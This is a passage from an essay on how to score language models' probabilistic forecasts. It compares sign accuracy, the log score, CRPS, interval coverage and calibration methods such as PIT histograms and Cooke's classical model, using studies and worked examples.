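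### Right direction, wrong size

Sign accuracy does not distinguish good priors from very bad ones in the study of regression priors by Riegler and colleagues. In their example on concrete strength, the moderately informative priors of all three models had the right direction for the effects, such as more strength with more cement and less with more water. But the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data was 1.09 for Gemini, 1.67 for Claude and 22.50 for ChatGPT, whose priors were too narrow for many of the variables. For the fine aggregate in the concrete, the divergence was 68.27 for ChatGPT's prior and 0.27 for each of the other two.

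Sign accuracy can rank the worse of two sets of priors higher. Gemini's weakly informative priors for heart disease all had a mean of zero, so they had no direction, but their average divergence was 1.55, compared with 4.04 for its moderately informative priors, which had the correct signs.

In the published version of the study, Riegler and colleagues explain where one overconfident prior came from. For the effect of being male on heart disease, ChatGPT and Claude both proposed a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, on a logarithmic scale. ChatGPT referred to published odds ratios of 1.8 to 2.5, whose logarithms run from about 0.6 to 0.9, and chose 0.3 to cover that range with a margin. Claude reasoned that men have about twice the risk, and the logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. Such medical knowledge settles the sign of the effect, but the spread of published averages does not show how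 far a particular data set may differ from all of them. In this data set, 46% of the patients had heart disease, far more than in the general population.

Studies of predicted treatment effects, the differences that interventions make, are often cited as further evidence that models can predict the direction of an effect. Researchers have a model answer in the role of many simulated participants, some of whom receive the intervention, and then compare the groups. This gives a best guess of the effect but usually no stated distribution for it.

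Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the actual effects in 70 survey experiments. This correlation doesn't measure sign accuracy, because adding a constant to every prediction could change many of the signs without changing the correlation. The correlation would also be the same if every prediction were ten times as large.

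Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, used GPT-4o to simulate the participants in three foreign-policy experiments and compared the signs of the simulated and human effects. In group settings, the signs matched in five of six comparisons. Four of the six matched under a stricter rule, which required both effects to be significantly positive, both significantly negative or both not significant. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For participants who decided alone, the predicted effects were typically off by 0.22 on the tasks' own scales, whereas estimates from a quarter of the human participants were off by about 0.09.

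With only six comparisons, guessing by coin toss would get at least five right 11% of the time. The experiments also tested well-known biases, such as taking more risks to avoid losses, so a forecaster who always predicted the textbook bias would probably have done well too. The strict rule can also overstate a model's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues examined which kinds of participants respond more strongly to a treatment, 91 of 108 comparisons matched, but in all 91 neither effect was significant.

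In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement in two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. When fine-tuned instead on a pilot sample from the trial itself, the models got the sign right in 8 of 20 comparisons in Sweden and 7 of 12 in Ghana. With both kinds of training, they got it right in 9 of 20 and 10 of 12.

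The near-chance Swedish figures are weak evidence against the models. The other four Swedish treatments changed vaccination by between −2.1 and 0.8 points, and none of these effects was distinguishable from zero, so their measured signs are not much better than chance as a guide to the true signs. The correlation benchmark largely avoids this problem because it contains only statistically significant correlations.

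Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured the size of the error but not its direction, so their main results do not show how often the models had the right sign. In a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, three small language models missed the true effects by about 9 percentage points on average, roughly twice the error of simple regression models. Li and Ji cite earlier studies in which simulations got the direction of effects right but overstated their size, and they recommend using predicted directions and rankings only to choose which ideas to test on people.

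### When the sign is enough for a decision

Direction is enough when the two possible mistakes are equally costly. Suppose that acting brings a gain g if an effect is positive and a loss l if it is negative, and that doing nothing brings neither. If q is the probability that the effect is positive, acting pays on average when q × g > (1 − q) × l, or

q > l / (g + l).

When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, so one only needs to know the sign of the median, which shows on which side of zero most of the probability lies. The correlation study uses the sign of the peak, which can differ from the sign of the median in a lopsided distribution.

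If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold for acting rises to 90%. A bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 has almost all of its probability above zero, so a user who trusted it would act. With the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.4 and cut-offs at −1 and 1, only about 88% lies above zero, so the user would not act. The two distributions have the same sign accuracy but lead to opposite decisions.

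Sign accuracy also does not distinguish hesitant errors from confident ones. Suppose the true correlation is −0.1. One forecaster's best guess is 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.7, and another's is 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.88 to 0.92. Each has made one sign error, but only the first forecaster's interval contains the true value, and over many questions that forecaster's intervals could contain it exactly 95% of the time.

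## The view that the log-likelihood is enough on its own

The density that a forecaster gave to the true value distinguishes a cautious forecaster from a reckless one, which sign accuracy does not. That density is low if the best guess is far off, if the distribution is so narrow that it leaves out the true value, or if it is so wide that no value gets much density. Many statisticians therefore think that the negative natural logarithm of this density alone measures everything that matters. They call it the *log score* of a single forecast. Its average over many forecasts is the information content, and lower is better.

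The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. *Scoring rules*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that all the scores on Metaculus, a forecasting website, are types of log score.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Some scoring rules encourage forecasters to misreport what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is scored by the density they report at the true value, rather than by its logarithm. Reporting the bell curve scores 0.28 on average. Reporting that all values between −0.5 and 0.5 are equally likely, and all others impossible, scores 0.38. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use a similar example to show that the plain density is a bad score, despite its intuitive appeal.

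A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive. Its expected value, by the forecaster's own beliefs, is best when the forecaster states those beliefs. It is strictly proper if anything else has a worse expected value. The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Let p be the density that the forecaster believes and q the density that the forecaster states. The expected log score is −∫ p ln q for stating q and −∫ p ln p for stating p, so the expected cost of stating q is

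∫ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ) dx.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Riegler and colleagues used to score their regression priors. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1. The negative of the divergence is ∫ p ln(q/p), so it is at most ∫ p (q/p − 1) = ∫ q − ∫ p. Both densities integrate to 1, so this upper bound is zero. The divergence therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only if q and p are the same distribution.

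The proof also holds if p is the true distribution of the outcomes. The expected log score then has two parts. One is the entropy of the true distribution, −∫ p ln p, which no forecaster can remove. The other is the divergence, which includes every fault in the stated distribution's centre, width or shape. This is the main reason to think that one number is enough.

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) distinguishes between how well a scoring rule encourages honest reports and how useful it is for evaluating them afterwards. Encouraging honesty matters for human experts who know how they will be scored, and would matter for a language model trained on its scores, but it matters much less for a model that answers with no reward attached. For evaluation, properness guarantees that no distribution scores better on average than the true one,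 but it does not determine which of two wrong distributions should rank higher.

### Why only the density at the true value counts

The log score is one of several proper scoring rules. Another is the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for what happened and 0 for everything else. Unlike the others, the log score is *local*, which means that it depends only on the density that the stated distribution assigns to the true value.

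Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, starts from the observation that scientists typically have no clear idea of how useful their results will be, and argues for measuring the information in them. As Gneiting and Raftery report his theorem, every proper local score of a density has the form

a × ln p(x) + f(x),

where a is a constant and f does not depend on the forecast. Apart from the choice of scale and a term that the forecaster cannot affect, the log score is therefore the only one. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved a version for three or more separate outcomes in 1966.

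McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) defends locality with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Both may be biased. Amy and Beatrice each give heads a probability of 70%. Amy gives 10% to tails followed by a six and 20% to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 15% to each. The coin lands heads. Their log scores are equal, but Amy's Brier score is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135, where lower is better, so Amy does worse on the Brier score because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled.

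The example is less persuasive when the outcomes are numbers, because some wrong numbers are closer to the truth than others. Suppose a correlation is 0.2, and two distributions give that value the same density. The first puts most of its remaining probability between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second puts it near −0.9. Both get the same log score, although most people would call the first a better forecast. Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's principle debatable for this reason, and note that atmospheric scientists have long argued for scores that take distance into account.

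Another argument for the log score is that it measures evidence. If two forecasters state distributions for the same questions, the difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the densities they gave to all the outcomes. I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. In the correlation study, the calibrated prior scored 0.42 nats per pair better than the uniform baseline, so ten typical pairs, if independent, favour the prior by a factor of about 70. No other proper score has this interpretation, so the log score is the natural choice for judging which of two models the data support.

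### Bell curves and the break-even error

For a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and an error e between its mean and the true value, the log score is

½ ln(2π) + ln s + e² / (2s²) = 0.919 + ln s + e² / (2s²).

Widening the distribution raises ln s and lowers the last term. Over many cases with the same s, the average score is lowest when s equals the root-mean-square error, so forecasters do best by stating a width that matches their errors. At that width, the last term averages one half and the average score is 1.419 + ln s. Halving both the errors and the width lowers this by 0.69 nats, so the score also rewards accuracy.

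GPT-4o wrote a standard deviation of 0.1 for most of the correlations in the study. With s = 0.1, a perfect guess scores −1.38 nats, and the uniform baseline always scores 0.69. The two are equal when

e² / (2 × 0.1²) = 0.69 + 1.38 = 2.08,

which gives an error of about 0.20. Any larger miss scores worse than a distribution that expresses complete ignorance. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4o's typical error was about 0.33, well past the break-even point.

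A wider distribution breaks even at a larger error, 0.33 for s = 0.2 and 0.47 for s = 0.4. But if the error exceeds 0.48, no bell curve around that best guess beats the baseline, whatever its width (ignoring the cut-off at −1 and 1).

### Negative scores and changes of unit

JWGFVR's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. “ignorance”*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, explains that the log score cannot be negative when the possible outcomes are separate events, such as rain or no rain, and that it is zero for a forecaster who gave 100% to what happened. Scores for continuous quantities have no such minimum, because a density can exceed 1.

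The score also changes with the unit of measurement. If a forecaster states a silver deficit in ounces instead of millions of ounces, the range of values becomes a million times wider and the density a million times smaller, which adds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, to the score. A score of 2 nats therefore can't be interpreted on its own, but the difference between the scores of two forecasts of the same quantity is the same in any unit.

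Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so a uniform distribution over that range is a natural baseline. A deficit has no upper limit, so no uniform distribution can cover all its possible values. Weather forecasters use the historical record as their baseline instead. They might compare a forecast of the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July with the distribution of past maximums on that date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases, because some quantities are much harder to predict than others. The same caution applies to two language models tested on different questions.

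Rounding also makes the log score exploitable. In a 2005 forecasting competition, some target values were discrete, and the log score rewarded entrants for putting artificially high density on exactly those values. Someone who knows that a data set lists correlations to two decimal places could do the same. Moving all the probability into spikes at 0.01, 0.02 and so on, each a hundredth as wide as the gap between them, would lower the score by 4.6 nats without adding any knowledge about the variables. Scoring the probability of the whole rounding interval removes the problem.

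### The unequal cost of narrow and wide distributions

A standard deviation of 0.1 is about 3.3 times too small for errors of 0.33. If k is the stated width divided by the correct one, the expected cost of the wrong width is

ln k + 1 / (2k²) − ½.

For a distribution 3.3 times too narrow, the loss is −1.19 + 5.45 − 0.5, or about 3.75 nats. For one 3.3 times too wide, it is 1.19 + 0.05 − 0.5, or about 0.74 nats. At a factor of ten, the losses are 47 and 1.8 nats respectively. The loss grows only logarithmically with extra width, whereas excessive narrowness multiplies the squared-error term by 1/k², which is about 11 for a factor of 3.3 and 100 for a factor of ten.

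Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that this asymmetry extends beyond bell curves. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster says 90% while another says 70%. Their expected Brier scores are equal because they are equally far from the truth. But overstating the probability worsens the expected log score by 0.044 nats, while understating it worsens the score by only 0.026, so the log score favors the more cautious forecaster. The spherical score, another proper rule, favors the other forecaster. Machete argues that choosing a score also means "deciding preferred departures" from the truth.

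He thinks the choice of score should depend on how the forecast is used. For seasonal drought forecasts in Britain he recommends the log score, because water companies that underestimate a rare drought may run short of water. For inflation forecasts he recommends the spherical score, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying. It is a separate question whether people who rely on language models lose more from narrow distributions than from wide ones, and by how much.

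The economist Reinhard Selten saw the asymmetry as a defect. He required that if one of two theories is right, the expected loss from believing the other should be the same whichever is right. The Brier score meets this requirement, but the log score does not, since the two losses for a factor of 3.3 are 3.75 and 0.74 nats.

McCutcheon replies that the Brier score's symmetry brings a worse defect. He imagines one forecaster who gives 50% to an event with a true probability of 25%, and another who gives 25% to an unrelated event with a true probability of 50%. The Brier score gives these two errors the same expected penalty. Each forecaster then also states the correct probability for the other's event, and McCutcheon scores their joint forecasts of both events. The expected Brier scores are now 0.750 and 0.766, although both forecasters have added only correct beliefs. Under the log score,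 correct additions of this kind add no penalty. This is a good reason not to treat Selten's symmetry as a requirement, but it does not show that the log score's own ratio of penalties suits every user.

### Single extreme misses and assumed shapes

Because the penalty for a miss grows with the square of the error, a single case can dominate the average when there are few questions. Suppose a model states 20 correlations, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and misses 19 of them by 0.1 and the last by 1.0. Each small miss scores −0.88 nats and the large one scores 48.6, so the average is about 1.6 nats. That is far worse than the uniform baseline, although the average without the last case would be −0.88, which is far better than the baseline.

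Selten also objected to the log score's sensitivity to very small probabilities. The score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which he called "an unforgivable sin". He pointed out that people rarely have good grounds for choosing between a probability of one in a hundred thousand and one in ten billion, although the choice can decide the comparison between two theories.

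McCutcheon thinks a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that happens deserves the infinite penalty, because such a forecaster would have accepted any bet against the event. He adds that the penalties for small probabilities are smaller than they seem. If a forecaster gives an event a one-in-a-trillion chance and it happens, the penalty is only about 40 bits, or 28 nats. If a tossed coin has a one-in-100,000 chance of landing on its edge or otherwise giving no result, a forecaster who states one in ten billion loses only about 0.0001 nats on average.

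This defence works for probabilities that the forecaster chose. A model that writes a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has not separately stated how likely a correlation of −0.5 is. The analyst sets that density by choosing a bell curve, whose tails fall off extremely fast. If the analyst instead mixes 95% of the same bell curve with 5% of the uniform distribution, the density never falls below 0.025, so the loss from any one miss is at most 3.7 nats. In the example with 20 correlations, this changes the average loss from 1.6 to −0.6 nats, which is better than the baseline, even though the best guesses and the stated standard deviations are the same.

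The problem is worse when a model states only an interval, as in the studies by Hobor and colleagues and by Qin and Andriushchenko. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to 0.70 as its 95% interval for a correlation. Distributions of several shapes fit that interval, and the log score depends on which one the analyst assumes.

| Assumed shape with 95% between 0.30 and 0.70 | Log score if the truth is 0.2 | Log score if the truth is −0.5 |
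|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.0 nats | 46.7 nats |
| Double exponential (a sharper peak and heavier tails) | 2.5 nats | 13.0 nats |
| Flat inside the interval, with 5% spread evenly over the rest of −1 to 1 | 3.5 nats | 3.5 nats |

The choice makes a difference of about one nat for a near miss and more than 40 nats for a large miss, all of which comes from the analyst's assumption. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score in this situation because it needs only the two end points.

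### Three forecasters with the same score

An average log score can lose information even when the shape is known exactly and the number of cases is unlimited. The following example shows this, and is adapted from a scenario that Gneiting and colleagues used to test measures of calibration. In each round, m is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation 1. In weather forecasting, m would be the current state of the atmosphere, and the outcome would be tomorrow's weather.

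All the forecasters see m. The ideal forecaster states the true distribution, with centre m and standard deviation 1. The narrow and wide forecasters also use centre m, but the narrow one states a standard deviation of 0.5 and the wide one 3.55. The reversed forecaster misreads the sign of m and states a bell curve with centre −m and standard deviation 2.24.

A centre of m leaves only the random variation around m as error, so the mean squared error is 1. With a centre of −m, the error is 2m plus the same variation, and the mean squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. The expected log scores follow from the formula for the normal distribution:

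- Ideal: 0.919 + ln 1 + 1/2 = 1.42
- Narrow: 0.919 + ln 0.5 + 1/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.919 − 0.693 + 2 = 2.23
- Wide: 0.919 + ln 3.55 + 1/(2 × 3.55²) = 0.919 + 1.267 + 0.040 = 2.23
- Reversed: 0.919 + ln 2.24 + 5/(2 × 2.24²) = 0.919 + 0.806 + 0.498 = 2.22

The outcome has the opposite sign to m only if the random variation points in the opposite direction to m and is larger than m. Each of these happens half the time, so a centre of m has the right sign in 75% of cases and a centre of −m in 25%.

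The narrow forecaster's 95% interval extends 0.98 either side of m and contains 67% of outcomes. The wide forecaster's interval extends almost 7 either side and contains practically all outcomes. The reversed forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, which is exactly what the forecaster states, so its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time.

| Forecaster | Log score | Sign accuracy | Coverage of 95% intervals |
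|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.42 nats | 75% | 95% |
| Narrow | 2.23 nats | 75% | 67% |
| Wide | 2.23 nats | 75% | nearly 100% |
| Reversed | 2.22 nats | 25% | 95% |

The log score correctly ranks the ideal forecaster first, but it gives the other three almost the same score, even though their faults would affect users very differently. For example, someone who bets on direction would do well with the narrow forecaster and badly with the reversed one, but someone who needs reliable limits could use the reversed forecaster's intervals and not the narrow one's.

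Sign accuracy and interval coverage show why a log score is poor. If sign accuracy is good, low coverage suggests that the distributions are too narrow, and coverage near 100% suggests that they are too wide. If coverage is right but the sign is wrong more often than chance, the model is predicting the relationship backwards, although its distributions are wide enough to account for the resulting errors. If coverage is right and sign accuracy is no better than chance, the distributions contain little information about individual cases but are wide enough to reflect that uncertainty.

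Each forecaster needs a different correction. The narrow one should double its standard deviation, and the wide one should divide its standard deviation by 3.55. The reversed one should change the sign of its centre and then reduce its standard deviation to 1. All three would then reach 1.42 nats.

### Ranking and diagnosis

Defenders of the log score can accept all of this and still argue that the score is enough for choosing between models. That choice requires a ranking, and a ranking requires a single number. Sign accuracy, coverage and the log score may rank the models differently, and the user then has to decide how much each counts. Ranking by the log score alone avoids that decision and at least puts a perfect forecaster first. Sign accuracy and coverage don't guarantee this. In the example, the narrow forecaster has the same sign accuracy as the ideal forecaster, and the reversed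 forecaster has the same coverage. On this view, only someone who wants to find out what is wrong with a model, and perhaps repair it, needs the other measures.

Gneiting and colleagues rank methods of forecasting wind speed by a proper score, and use separate checks of calibration and sharpness to find where each method goes wrong. In slides for a talk, Gneiting described scoring rules as "one facet of forecast verification only".

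The reply is right about choosing between forecasters whose distributions must be used as they are, but the better choice can change if the user can correct them. Suppose another forecaster in the example does not see m and always states the long-run distribution of the outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √2. Its expected log score is 1.77 nats, which ranks above the narrow forecaster's 2.23 because lower is better. Yet the narrow forecaster has much better information, and would score 1.42 if its stated standard deviation were doubled. A user should therefore choose the narrow forecaster only if they can make that change. Ranking forecasters by their log score after the best rescaling of the widths would deal with this case and still give a single number.

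Requiring a score to be proper narrows the choice but leaves several candidates, and the ranking of imperfect forecasts can also depend on which one is used. Machete notes that Bickel compared the log, quadratic and spherical scores on the same forecasts and got different rankings. A comparison of British inflation forecasts, by contrast, found that the log score and two others ranked the two sets of forecasts similarly.

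### A milder score for the whole distribution

The most common alternative for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits it to Matheson and Winkler, who published it in 1976. It uses the cumulative distribution F, where F(y) is the stated probability that the value is at most y. Once the true value x is known, the right answer is 0 for every y below x and 1 for every other y. The CRPS adds up the squared differences over all y:

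CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy.

Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form of the CRPS, the average distance between x and a random draw from the stated distribution, minus half the average distance between two such draws. The CRPS is therefore in the same unit as the quantity, and lower is again better. For a single number stated without uncertainty, it is the absolute error. Unlike the log score, it gives credit for probability close to the true value. It also needs no density, so the trick of putting spikes at rounded values no longer works.

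For a normal distribution with z = (x − μ)/s, the formula is

CRPS = s × [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. In the worked example from the beginning, with a best guess of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a CRPS of 0.24 and one of 0.4 gives 0.18. The uniform baseline scores 0.19. The order is the same as under the log score, but the gaps are much smaller. For large misses the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, so the miss by 1.0 that cost 48.6 nats has a CRPS of only 0.94.

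Gneiting and Raftery compared several scores on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each made 48 hours ahead from five runs of a weather model with different starting conditions. The average of the five runs was typically off by 3.30 millibars, but their spread was only 2.13, so the forecasts were overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery turned each forecast into a bell curve, multiplied all the standard deviations by the same factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. It was 2.41 for the log score and 1.62 for the CRPS. For the plain density, which is not a proper score, the best factor was 0.05, which narrows each curve to near certainty.

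They attribute the high factor for the log score to cases in which the five runs happened to agree closely and were all wrong. A few such cases lowered the score enough to widen the distributions for all the others. Gong and Castro Fernandez also chose the width of their calibrated prior by the average log score, so a few large misses may have influenced their σ of 0.4 in the same way.

Whether a model beats an uninformative baseline can depend on the choice of score. In the correlation study, the Gaussian prior scored 4.10 nats, far worse than the uniform baseline. But with a standard deviation of 0.1 and normally distributed errors of about 0.33, its expected CRPS would be about 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the baseline on evenly spread correlations. Correcting the width would improve it only to about 0.19. By this measure, GPT-4o's distributions were clearly informative and their narrowness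 was a minor fault. The log score is the better guide for sorting correlations by surprise, because the sorting uses the density itself, but the CRPS is probably a better measure of how useful the distribution is to someone who only wants to know roughly how large a correlation is.

The CRPS tends to penalize distributions that are too narrow less than those that are too wide. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, stating a width 3.3 times too small raises the expected CRPS by 0.10, and stating one 3.3 times too large raises it by 0.33. The log score has the opposite asymmetry. The CRPS asymmetry depends on measuring the mistake as a ratio, since a stated width of 0.5 raises the expected CRPS slightly more than one of 1.5.

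In the constructed example, the CRPS distinguishes the three forecasters that have the same log score, giving 0.61 to the narrow one, 0.94 to the wide one and 1.26 to the reversed one. The ideal forecaster scores 0.56. But the CRPS can also give very different forecasters the same score. A forecaster who sees m and states it as a certainty has an expected CRPS of √(2/π), or about 0.80, and so does one who always states the long-run distribution. The first gets the sign right 75% of the time, but its intervals have zero width and never contain the outcome. The second gives no direction, and its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time.

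## The view that coverage comes first

People who put coverage first think that someone who states a 95% interval is claiming that such intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time. If the claim is false, they think accurate best guesses don't make up for it. They therefore reject any average that gives the same score to a forecaster whose intervals never contain the outcome and one whose 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time.

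Their best argument is that a user can see when an interval is too wide but not when it is too narrow. If a model puts the 2025 silver deficit between 0 and 500 million ounces, the user knows at once that the interval is of little use and can look elsewhere. An interval from 110 to 115 looks excellent, and the user learns only later that the deficit was 117.6. A single user also can't work out the right correction, because that takes many questions with known answers. If a shop stocks bread up to a 95% quantile that is really an 80% one, it runs out on one day in five instead of one in twenty, and the owner could not have known this from the forecast.

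In *Verification*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) call calibration "the most fundamental aspect of forecast skill" because nobody can make the best use of a forecast without it.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues advise maximising sharpness subject to calibration, which turns this priority into a rule for choosing between forecasters. Every candidate must be calibrated, and the sharpest of those that are is chosen.

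The rule works well on the constructed forecasters who had nearly equal log scores. It rejects the narrow forecaster, with 67% coverage, and the wide one, with nearly 100%. The ideal forecaster, the reversed forecaster and the one who always states the long-run distribution all have exactly 95% coverage. Their intervals are 3.9, 8.8 and 5.5 units wide, so the rule picks the ideal forecaster.

Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that this is true in general, and that finding the sharpest calibrated forecast therefore means finding the ideal one. They call this the sharpness principle and deliberately state it loosely, because whether it holds depends on how strict the test of calibration is. A test that checks only average coverage is not strict enough for the principle to hold.

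The rule also needs a tolerance when applied to real forecasts. None of the four priors in the correlation study reached 95% coverage, so applying the rule strictly would mean rejecting all four.

### How precisely a test measures coverage

If the true coverage is p and a test has n independent cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For 95% intervals, the standard error of measured coverage is 0.48 percentage points with the 2,096 pairs of the correlation benchmark, 1.6 points with 178 questions and 4.9 points with 20. Measured coverage usually falls within two standard errors of the true rate, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily score 92% or 98% on 178 questions, but would hardly ever score 93% on 2,096. A test needs about 185 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 90% coverage from 95%.

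Cases are often not independent. If pairs of columns came in groups of ten that always hit or missed together, 2,096 pairs would count as only about 210 independent pairs, and the standard error would be 1.5 points. Meteorologists have the same problem with neighbouring places and consecutive days. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), the meteorologist Hamill warns that a significance test of calibration requires cases far enough apart in time and space to be independent.

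### Cooke's classical model

Specialists in human expert judgement have put calibration first since the 1980s. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed a method in 1988, now known as the classical model, which analysts have used in fields including volcanology, public health and investment banking. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes the method. Each expert states 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantities of interest and for about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst scores the experts on the calibration questions and combines their distributions, giving more weight to those who scored well.

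It uses two separate scores. For the calibration score, the three quantiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If the observed shares in M questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the analyst computes

2M × Σ sᵢ ln( sᵢ / pᵢ )

and looks up the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. (For large M, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.) Suppose that three of ten true values fall below an expert's 5% quantile, three fall above the 95% quantile, and two fall in each of the middle ranges. The formula gives 15.0, and the calibration score is about 0.002.

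The information score measures sharpness, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a uniform one over a range that covers all the experts' answers. It does not reward the expert for being right.

The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score. Within a study, information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, whereas calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration with narrow intervals. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. This is close to the rule of Gneiting and colleagues, with a gradual penalty added to the strict condition.

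Most experts are poorly calibrated. In the 33 applications of the classical model that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of 322 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, the scores of nine experts ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Weighting all nine equally gave a combined distribution that scored 0.044. The classical model gave weight to only two of them and scored 0.928. Better calibration did not require wider intervals here, since the equally weighted 90% intervals were on average 34% wider than the classical model's. The score of 0.928 is biased upward, though, because the analysts used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to score the result.

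The classical model is a precedent for reporting complementary measures, but it lacks one of the three used for language models, because it doesn't score the best guess for either its sign or its distance from the truth. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain that distances are hard to average over questions with different units. They also describe two experts who give the same 5% and 95% quantiles for ten questions, but one of them has four medians that are exactly right. Oddly, that expert gets a lower calibration score, 0.39 compared with 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts as lying in the range below it.

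Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, since both experts are well calibrated. They recommend using at least 15 calibration questions in most studies, and comparing scores across studies only after adjusting for the number of questions. The calibration score is a p-value, so it measures how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how large the miscalibration is. With thousands of questions, as in tests of language models, a trivial departure from 95% coverage would give a score near zero, so coverage itself is easier to interpret.

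### Checking every level at once

A forecasting method can have accurate coverage at one level but not at another. Gneiting and colleagues tested three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. A standard time-series method came closest to nominal coverage for 90% intervals, at 90.4%. But its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of the 5,136 observations, the worst of the three.

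The *probability integral transform*, or PIT, checks all levels together. For each case, it is the probability that the stated distribution gave to values up to and including the true one:

PIT = F(x),

where F is the stated cumulative distribution and x the true value. In the worked example with a best guess of 0.5 and a true correlation of 0.2, the PIT is 0.001 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.23 for one of 0.4. If a model is calibrated, 10% of true values lie below its 10% quantiles, 20% below its 20% quantiles, and so on. Its PIT values are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a histogram of them is flat.

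The shape of an uneven histogram suggests what is wrong. Distributions that are too narrow leave many true values in the tails, so the histogram is U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and best guesses that are consistently too high or too low give a slope. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen illustrate these shapes with outcomes simulated from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three of their forecasts, the normal distribution gives the shares in the outermost bars of a 20-bar histogram, where each bar should hold 5%.

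| Stated distribution | Lowest bar | Highest bar | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 0.75 (too narrow) | 10.9% | 10.9% | 78% |
| Mean 0, SD 2 (too wide) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 99.9% |
| Mean 0.5, SD 1 (too high) | 12.6% | 1.6% | 86% |

The last column is the share in the 18 bars between the outermost ones, so the histogram shows the coverage of the central intervals. The histogram also distinguishes the narrow forecast from the one that is too high, although both have low coverage.

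### Passing the test without knowledge

The most obvious objection to putting coverage first is that a forecast can pass without using any information about the question. The uniform baseline nearly did so in the correlation study, with 92.3% coverage. Its interval, from −0.95 to 0.95, leaves out 2.5% of the range at each end, so it would contain 95% of the true correlations if they were spread evenly.

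The shortfall comes from how Gong and Castro Fernandez balanced the sample. The two outermost of their ten bins, below −0.8 and above 0.8, hold 400 Kaggle pairs. If these were spread evenly within their bins, 100 would lie below −0.95 or above 0.95, but the baseline missed about 160 pairs in all. Correlations in the Kaggle collection crowd towards the extremes, and drawing the same number from each bin doesn't correct the crowding within a bin. The baseline's good coverage is therefore due to the design of the sample, and the same intervals would miss more often in the original collection.

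A forecaster who always states the long-run distribution, called a *climatological* forecaster in meteorology, also passes. In a simulation of 10,000 cases by Gneiting and colleagues, this forecaster's 90% intervals contained 90.7% of outcomes, and its PIT histogram was flat. The ideal forecaster, whose intervals contained 90.0%, did no better on either check.

A forecaster who knows even less can also reach 95% coverage by stating the whole range from −1 to 1 for 19 correlations out of 20 and the interval from 0.998 to 0.999 for the twentieth. Coverage will be almost exactly 95%, although no single interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

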